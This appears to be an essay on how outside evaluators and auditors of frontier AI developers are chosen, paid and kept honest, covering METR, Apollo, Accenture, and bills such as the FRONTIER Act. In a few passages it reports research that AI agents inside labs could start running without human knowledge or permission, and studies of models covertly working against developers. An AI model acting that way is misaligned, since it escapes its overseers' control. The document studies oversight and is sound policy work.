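Another job for outside evaluators is to check whether a company keeps its own promises. Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will apply when a model has those capabilities. To check compliance, an outsider has to read internal records and interview staff, which requires much more access than testing a model.

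A company can keep every promise in a weak framework, so someone also has to judge whether the framework is good enough and whether the company has made a good enough case that its risks are low. METR did a version of this when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and METR published its view that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

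Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, thinks people too often confuse producing facts, such as test scores, with judging what they imply. He doubts that one organisation needs to do both. If he is right, more groups could take part, because a group can be good at judging evidence without being able to run large tests.

### The terms private evaluators accept

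The table compares five arrangements that are in force or due to start.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who controls access | Who controls publication | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR's donors, with free model use from developers | OpenAI | OpenAI reviews and approves | METR can test the model after release |
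| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI offers all its assessors payment | OpenAI | Apollo, subject to OpenAI's redactions | No legal penalty |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Rules unsettled | No legal penalty |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developer and institute, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | Developer | Depends on the agreement | The institute can test released models |
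| Illinois compliance audits, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer, under a legal duty to have an audit | Developer publishes a summary | Breach of state law |

METR is funded mainly by donations, and it accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees. Even so, METR's *Updates* record funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR does accept free use of developers' models, in amounts it calls significant.

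OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers every outside assessor money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. An assessor may still expect to lose the next contract if its result is harsh, as the boiler inspector did.

The contract extracts that OpenAI published also require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research from the work. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

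METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies saw the report a week before publication and could redact their own non-public information, but had no right to approve the report. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part.

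In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme the company announced in November is narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes its terms. Apollo Research is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.

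Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, which may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Its researchers can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they verify it independently. However, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when the company has refused to confirm something.

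Of the other three assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

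Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports another objection. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about things they hadn't thought to ask. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

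Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

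### Government testers and new laws

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are tax-funded, but they can see a model before its release only if its developer agrees. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

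That is a good result for a tax-funded tester, but an easy case, because a company wants to hear about a flaw it can repair. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would cost the company much more, and both institutes' agreements with OpenAI leave the release decision to the company. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim objects that frontier developers still decide what to release and when. A government evaluator can therefore be strict without affecting what is released.

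The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Free access lowers the cost of an evaluation, but the developer still has a large say in who carries it out. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

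American state laws have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers will still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial.

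### An auditor with only five clients

Even an auditor free to work as it chose would have few clients, because only six companies signed the accord and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, acknowledges that there are also few outside organisations able to carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

The table applies the honesty condition, d(V + L) ≥ e × c, to two auditors, each with a total income of 50 and no added penalty (L = 0). As in the boiler example, the chance of exposure (d) is 0.1 and the chance that a refused client leaves (e) is 0.8.

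| Auditor's clients | Value of one client (c) | Other business (V) | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of a false approval | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, worth 10 each | 10 | 40 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | Lenient |
| Fifty, worth 1 each | 1 | 49 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 49 = 4.9 | Honest |

Each client brings in a fifth of the first auditor's income and a fiftieth of the second's. At these rates, as with the boiler inspector, an auditor stays honest only if no client is worth more than an eighth of the rest of its business, so an auditor with equal clients needs at least nine. An auditor that had all six companies in the accord as clients, at equal fees, would be honest only if the chance of losing a client it refused were 0.5 or less. A penalty of 40 would be enough to keep the auditor with five clients honest, but that is four fifths of the value of its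 whole business.

The chance that an evaluator will lose a client by being strict is the hardest of these numbers to guess. A developer that dismisses a respected evaluator will find few replacements, and journalists are now paying attention. But an American developer can drop a strict evaluator without hiring another. If it wants to honour the accord, any independent evaluator may be enough, including a more lenient one.

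Accenture has so many clients that Anthropic's fee is unlikely to matter much to the firm as a whole, but their joint business group gives Accenture more to lose by offending Anthropic. Accenture's other business discourages it from favoring Anthropic only if those clients would leave after a poorly done AI evaluation, and a company that hires Accenture to run its payroll may not care.

### Withholding access

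An evaluator that takes no fees still depends on the developer, because it cannot work without access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. If the developer turns it away next year, the evaluator loses that access, which works like exit even though no money changes hands. In the honesty condition, c is then what the access is worth to the evaluator, rather than 0. Government institutes that rely on voluntary agreements face the same pressure.

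In its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to let them withdraw silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It also disclosed that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This is mild evidence of leniency, since careful writers cut weak claims anyway, but an evaluator with more to hide would not have disclosed it.

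Refusing payment from developers still helps, because it lets an evaluator build up income that no developer controls. Suppose an evaluator values its access to each of five developers at 10, and also receives 60 from donors who would leave if they caught it covering for a company. A false approval now puts 100 at risk. If the chance of exposure is 0.1, the expected loss is 10, while refusing to approve loses 8, so the evaluator stays honest. If redactions hide the evidence and halve the chance of exposure to 0.05, the expected loss from a false approval falls to 5 and the evaluator becomes lenient. An evaluator therefore needs the right to publish its evidence as well as independent funding.

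METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 shows both pressures. METR spent about eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

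The same episode counts against the fear that developers punish strict evaluators. In May, METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's February risk report, yet by August Anthropic was giving METR more internal data than before. METR then found that Anthropic's public risk report for August understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But this is one company, and its chief executive was by then calling for the whole industry to slow down, so a finding of rapid progress did not contradict his public statements.

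Evaluators can also work without a developer's permission, because a developer cannot easily keep them away from a model that anyone can use. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no involvement from either, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But outsiders cannot test internal models or read internal records unless the company lets them. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems, for example, were running in one of OpenAI's own exercises.

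Another possible response is to give a bad mark to any developer that refuses access. If every evaluator did this, developers would gain nothing by hiding a problem. Buck Shlegeris warns that a rating that assumes the worst is no longer a best estimate of the risk, and that the company can easily discredit it with people who know more. When the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible.

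Otherwise, outsiders can learn what a company has not chosen to show only from its employees. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, CNBC reported. If so, the dismissals have made exposure less likely, whatever the reason for them.

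### "Frontier AI Auditing" and AVERI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for stricter terms. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. It would require auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information, and audits to cover the whole company, including the models it uses internally and how it makes decisions about safety. A test of a single model before release, like METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol, is much narrower.

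Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Kahn calls this "treaty grade" assurance, meaning it is good enough for international agreements. At every level, a conclusion should lapse when its assumptions stop being true, because developers change their models constantly.

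The paper's rules on independence correspond closely to the honesty condition. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers, which would make conflicts of interest easier to expose. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors and so lower e. A new body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which would raise L. This body would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised American financial auditors since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The few people qualified to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be checking, so anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

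The proposal is less definite about how auditors should be paid. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Until someone settles on one, standard terms will stop a developer from bargaining for an easy audit, but the developer can still hire an auditor known for giving easy audits. Some of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

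The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI, where he advised on policy, and left in October 2024. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits and works on standards for them. It does not plan to conduct audits itself, so it does not risk losing audit clients. Kahn reported that by its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer with a commercial interest in audits.

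AVERI also accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, except executives. METR refuses money from such employees because it judges their companies. AVERI has less reason to refuse, but it hopes to shape the standards that every auditor applies, and weak standards would undermine even an honest audit.

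## Letting AI developers choose among licensed verifiers

Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors. A government could instead let them choose only among verifiers it has licensed, and revoke the licence of any that prove lenient. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first proposed this for AI in December 2019. Their full version, *Regulatory Markets*, appeared in a law journal in 2026. That July, six members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill with much the same structure.

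### Competing to meet a public target

Hadfield and Clark argue that lawmakers cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements as fast as AI changes, so they leave much of the detail to industry standards bodies. As a result, private organisations make value judgements, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency, that democracies normally make through politics and law.

Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome, and the government keeps auditing them afterwards. Every firm in the industry must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one.

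A private regulator of banks might, for example, write software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. A bank would prefer that regulator to a rival that caught the same amount of fraud by sending in a team for a month. Hadfield and Clark expect this kind of competition to attract investment in regulatory technology, which they doubt the public sector will build. A regulator could also spread its costs by getting licences in many countries, each with its own required outcomes.

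Competition would therefore improve the regulators' competence, while the government would decide how strict they had to be. This division of roles is also meant to answer the objection that firms will shop for leniency. A regulator that attracted banks by overlooking fraud would miss the government's target and could lose its licence. In the honesty condition, d(V + L) ≥ e × c, the government's audits raise the chance of exposure (d) and the threat of losing the licence raises the penalty (L). Refused clients can still move to another regulator, so the scheme is safe only if the government notices false approvals often enough.

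A government can easily notice a lenient regulator when the bad outcome is common. It can count fraudulent transactions, for example, and compare regulators within months. The catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI are rare or have never happened, so the government has little to count. Suppose five developers operate for five years, and a careful regulator holds each developer's yearly risk of a catastrophe to 1%, while a lenient one lets it reach 2%. The chance of no catastrophe is 78% under the careful regulator and 60% under the lenient one, so the government would learn very little from a clean record about which regulator it had licensed. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to find in the private sector.

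Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work everywhere. Frontier AI may be one of the harder places to use them, even though AI prompted the proposal.

### Paying regulators to stay alert

A government that relies on private regulators also has to decide what to reward them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this choice with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whatever has worked best. In the model, paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch can easily fail, even though it gives them a reason to look hard.

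Companies learn how much effort each regulator makes, then behave well under a capable one and cut corners under a weak one. The capable regulator therefore catches nobody, earns no bounties, and cannot recover what it spent on better methods. Other regulators see this and do not try to improve.

Bova and his co-authors recommend "vigilant incentives," under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have detected. The table shows the difference with invented numbers. Thorough checking costs a regulator 3 per company, while cheap checking costs nothing and catches one unsafe company in five. The example assumes for now that the government discovers every miss.

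| Payment rule | Thorough regulator, whose companies behave | Cheap regulator, whose companies cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each unsafe company caught | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| 10 for each company, unless the regulator missed something | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

With these numbers, thorough checking is more profitable under the second rule as long as the government discovers at least 37.5% of the misses. Below that, the cheap regulator keeps its fee often enough to make more profit.

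Letting companies choose their regulator makes the government's task harder. If the cheap regulator attracts twice as many companies as the thorough one, the government has to discover about 81% of the misses for thoroughness to pay. Vigilant incentives therefore work best where a regulator's number of clients does not depend on pleasing them.

### Legal protection as the reward

Hadfield and Clark would require firms to buy regulation. In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version for frontier AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, and developers could choose to be certified by one of them. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models.

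Developers have a reason to care about their certifier's quality because they could lose the protection if the government withdrew the certifier's authority. Suppose the protection is worth 30 to a developer, and a lax certifier would save the developer 5 in safety work. If the lax certifier is 20 percentage points more likely to lose its authority, choosing it brings an expected loss of 6, more than the 5 saved, so the strict certifier is the better choice. This weakens the motive for regulator shopping while leaving developers free to switch.

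But protection from lawsuits also takes away one of the pressures that keep a firm careful. Say care costs 10, a careless firm can expect to pay 8 in damages and lose 4 in sales, and there are no fines. Carelessness costs 12, so the firm takes care. If a certificate removes 6 of the damages, carelessness costs only 6, and the firm will take care only if the certifier catches careless firms at least two times in three and cancels their protection when it does.

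If courts would seldom have made a developer pay damages anyway, the liability shield does little harm, but it also gives the developer little reason to opt in. Developers have the most reason to opt in where the shield removes the most legal pressure.

Fathom, a nonprofit that helps fund AVERI, has promoted a similar arrangement to state legislatures. It calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill along these lines, SB 813, under which the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. The original version also gave developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. The bill failed.

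Connecticut adopted a pilot of independent verification in 2026. That year Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). A pilot can show whether competent verifiers come forward and what they charge. It is harder to find out whether they are lenient, because somebody would have to repeat their checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

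### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. It is compulsory for the companies it covers, so it resembles Hadfield and Clark's scheme more than Ball's.

The bill requires two kinds of outside check. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed IVO. The IVO judges whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only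 internally.

The bill requires a developer to reduce the risk of catastrophe enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. It defines a catastrophe by its results, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant must submit a plan with its proposed tests, metrics and methods, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write detailed conflict-of-interest rules. Developers don't have to retain an IVO until at least a year after the first licensed IVO has room for a client, so the requirement never takes effect if no applicant qualifies.

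Once hired, the IVO can demand access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer may impose security rules, but the IVO must describe in its report any serious limit on what it saw. It reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any faults, and the IVO has another seven to say whether it thinks the fixes are adequate. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

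An IVO that learns its conclusion no longer holds must say so within seven days. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's use or development.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection. This does not apply if the IVO had identified the fault, recommended an adequate correction, and can show that the developer failed to carry it out. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, outdated methods and a loss of independence.

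The bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, omits this immunity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence.

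The sections on licensing and verification contain no rotation rule and no minimum term for an IVO. A developer can replace its IVO at any time without giving a reason.

### The bill and the honesty condition

| Provision | Effect on the honesty condition |
|---|---|
| Reports reach the government and the developer together | Raises d, because the developer cannot bury a finished report |
| The government can see unredacted reports and the material behind them, which both sides keep for five years | Raises d |
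| The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check findings | Raises d, most of all if a different IVO does the work |
| Revocation when verified models prove inadequately protected | Raises L and makes the loss of V more certain |
| Exception for an IVO that flagged the fault | Keeps V safe for an honest IVO |
| Conflict-of-interest rules, still to be written | Could lower c by keeping an IVO from doing other work for its clients |
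| Immunity from most lawsuits | Lowers L |
| Yearly GAO report | May raise d slightly, and leaves e alone unless Congress acts on it |
| Developer picks the IVO and can replace it | Leaves e as it was |

In the earlier example, an auditor has five clients worth 10 each. Refusing a client costs it 8, and a false approval costs it only 4. Revocation would also take away the client it had favoured, so L is 10 and the cost of a false approval rises to 5. That is still less than 8, so the auditor would stay lenient unless the bill's reporting and access rules raised the chance of exposure from 0.10 to at least 0.16.

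That is a plausible improvement, given how little outsiders can see now. METR has had to work under terms that let companies remove evidence from its published reports. Under the bill, the government would have the full reports and could review a redaction if a state attorney general objected. The public would still see only the redacted copies, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

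Exposing false approvals also requires officials who can tell them from disputable ones. Two honest IVOs could reasonably disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe, so an IVO accused of leniency could usually defend its judgement. The Under Secretary would need staff capable of overruling it. Extra assessments help only if the government orders them often, as in Gujarat, where independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings.

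Immunity removes the threat of lawsuits. For a small IVO, which could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, that threat would add to L only what the IVO owned. But if the auditor in the example had assets of 30, a lawsuit that took them all would raise L from 10 to 40. At the original chance of exposure, a false approval would then cost the auditor 8 on average, just enough to keep it honest. This probably overstates the effect of lawsuits, since victims can sue only after a disaster, while the Under Secretary can revoke a licence before one.

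The immunity is also broad. It depends on whether the IVO held a licence when it made the assessment, so an IVO that later loses its licence for poor work would keep its immunity. Since the exception covers only death and serious injury, a company bankrupted by a cyberattack could not sue even an IVO that had lied. Section 5 of the bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings, but the section's fines of up to $1 million a day apply to developers, while the IVO risks losing its licence.

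The exception for IVOs that flagged a fault makes it safer for them to report problems honestly, because they do not lose their licence if the developer refuses to act. It also gives them a reason to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of, and the few recommendations that matter may be hard to find in a report with 200 of them.

The threat of revocation is credible only if other IVOs can take over the work. US rules sustained demand for the big credit rating agencies even after their ratings had failed, and the bill would create similar captive demand for IVOs. If there are only two, revoking one's license would leave every developer with the other. Officials may tolerate poor work to avoid that, which would make the effective penalty much weaker than the bill implies.

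Today a developer that dislikes its evaluator can do without one, but the bill would require very large developers to have a licensed IVO. Licensing also keeps out anyone whose plan is plainly inadequate. But each licensed IVO may use its own methods, and nothing in the sections on licensing and verification stops a developer from sounding out several before hiring one. Skreta and Veldkamp's model of bond ratings suggests that the developer would tend to end up with the most favourable honest opinion.

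A strict report can also lead to a suspension, which gives the developer more reason to look for a more lenient IVO next time. The developer cannot withdraw the strict report, and its next filing must name the new IVO, so an alert official would notice the change and could order an extra assessment. The Under Secretary could also set minimum terms or require rotation under the bill's general power to make rules for IVOs, but Congress would be leaving the most important variable in the condition to an official whose position does not exist yet.

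### The case for letting developers choose

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a risk-based national framework. The bill would require the GAO to look for barriers to a "competitive and robust" supply of IVOs and recommend ways to protect their independence. The sponsors evidently see both competition and independence as necessary, and they expect to adjust the rules as the market develops.

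Fathom welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. It argues that AI is advancing faster than society is learning to control it. Competition might narrow that gap, as Hadfield and Clark describe, because a verifier could win clients by finding a better test for hidden misbehaviour. A single public agency would have less reason to develop such a test, and it would have to hire from the same small pool of experts while offering civil service pay.

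Choice also protects a developer from a bad verifier. Some IVOs will be slow or misunderstand the technology, and some may leak secrets. England's Building Safety Regulator left people in unsafe flats waiting for months while their landlords had no other regulator to go to. Under the bill, a developer whose IVO took four months to understand a new training method could hire a better one. Assigning IVOs by lot would remove that option, and it would not match verifiers to the systems they know best.

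These arguments are stronger for the FRONTIER Act than for the voluntary arrangements now in force, because the bill fixes several problems unrelated to who chooses the verifier. It gives the verifier a legal right to information, so the developer cannot punish a harsh finding by withholding records, and it sends the result straight to the government. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, objected to an earlier draft but praised the "strong auditing provisions" in this one, while still hoping for improvements, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. OpenAI also supports the bill, which may be because it wants outside checks, because it prefers one federal system in which it picks its verifier, or both.

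### The conflict of interest

Critics mainly object that a developer could hire a different verifier after the first contract. The bill bans paying for results in the yearly compliance audits, which stops a developer from offering a bonus for a pass but not from changing auditors the next year. For IVOs, the bill leaves such matters to the Under Secretary's rules. It neither sets a fee nor creates a common fund, so the developer would presumably negotiate and pay the price. Gujarat's factories also bought their audits from a limited list of approved firms, and the auditors filed false reports for years.

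Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that the state's legislators are still considering whether to require audits, and how to keep an auditor impartial when the company it checks has hired it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, replied that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. Both points bear on leniency, since a verifier hired by the company it checks can use a vague standard to please that company without breaking a rule.

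Germer (2026), an accountant, argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting material. It puts less weight on a running record of the developer's own safety decisions, which an IVO would need to find out what the company knew and when. Without that record, an IVO that arrives every six months may be reading explanations the company wrote afterwards.

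Employees could fill some of that gap, but they would be taking a risk. The bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that whistleblowers still have no avenue for reporting breaches of the new rules themselves. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the sponsors' earlier draft protected whistleblowers across the whole industry and that the FRONTIER Act dropped those protections entirely. It calls the omission odd, because an employee can use the new reporting channel but may lose her job for it. Protecting employees would be one of the easiest ways to raise d, since an IVO could not be sure that its client's staff would keep quiet about a false approval.

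Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", pointing to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. A paper she co-wrote that month warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act partly addresses her first concern, because an IVO's warning can lead to an emergency order. It also spares smaller developers, which reduces the risk of a moat among AI companies, though a costly licence could still protect the first few IVOs from competitors.

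Congress could address these objections without abolishing choice. A minimum contract of several years would weaken a developer's threat to leave its independent verification organization (IVO), as would requiring government approval for any change of IVO. US bank regulators already restrict troubled banks from switching regulators in a similar way. Congress could also pay IVOs from a common fund, or let insurers or a public body choose the IVO.

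### Trahan's revision

On 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the next House, Trahan published a summary of a new version. According to a notice on Targeted News Service, the full text would follow, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not yet released it. According to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

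The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The reported changes don't address who picks the IVO. The audits would make verifiers' job harder, because much of the evidence would lie inside a company's research process, where outsiders are least likely to notice a lenient report.

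The largest change concerns state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed the ban at laws such as Illinois's SB 315. The revision would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. A state could then try to limit switching between verifiers or assign its own auditors to developers, but the courts would have to accept such a rule as more protective.

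The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill in the Utah legislature's coming session.

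## AI oversight without the developer's choice: government review, assigned auditors and insurers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could still replace its licensed verifier, or IVO, after one strict report. A government could remove that threat by reviewing models itself or by assigning an auditor to each developer. It could also require developers to buy insurance. Developers would still choose their insurer, but the insurer would have to pay out if it misjudged them.

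### Government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Before releasing a powerful new model, or deploying one it had substantially modified, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training and safety tests. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace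 the government.

The current federal arrangement is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a framework in which developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access to a new model, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. Congressman Josh Gottheimer said in a statement that day that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

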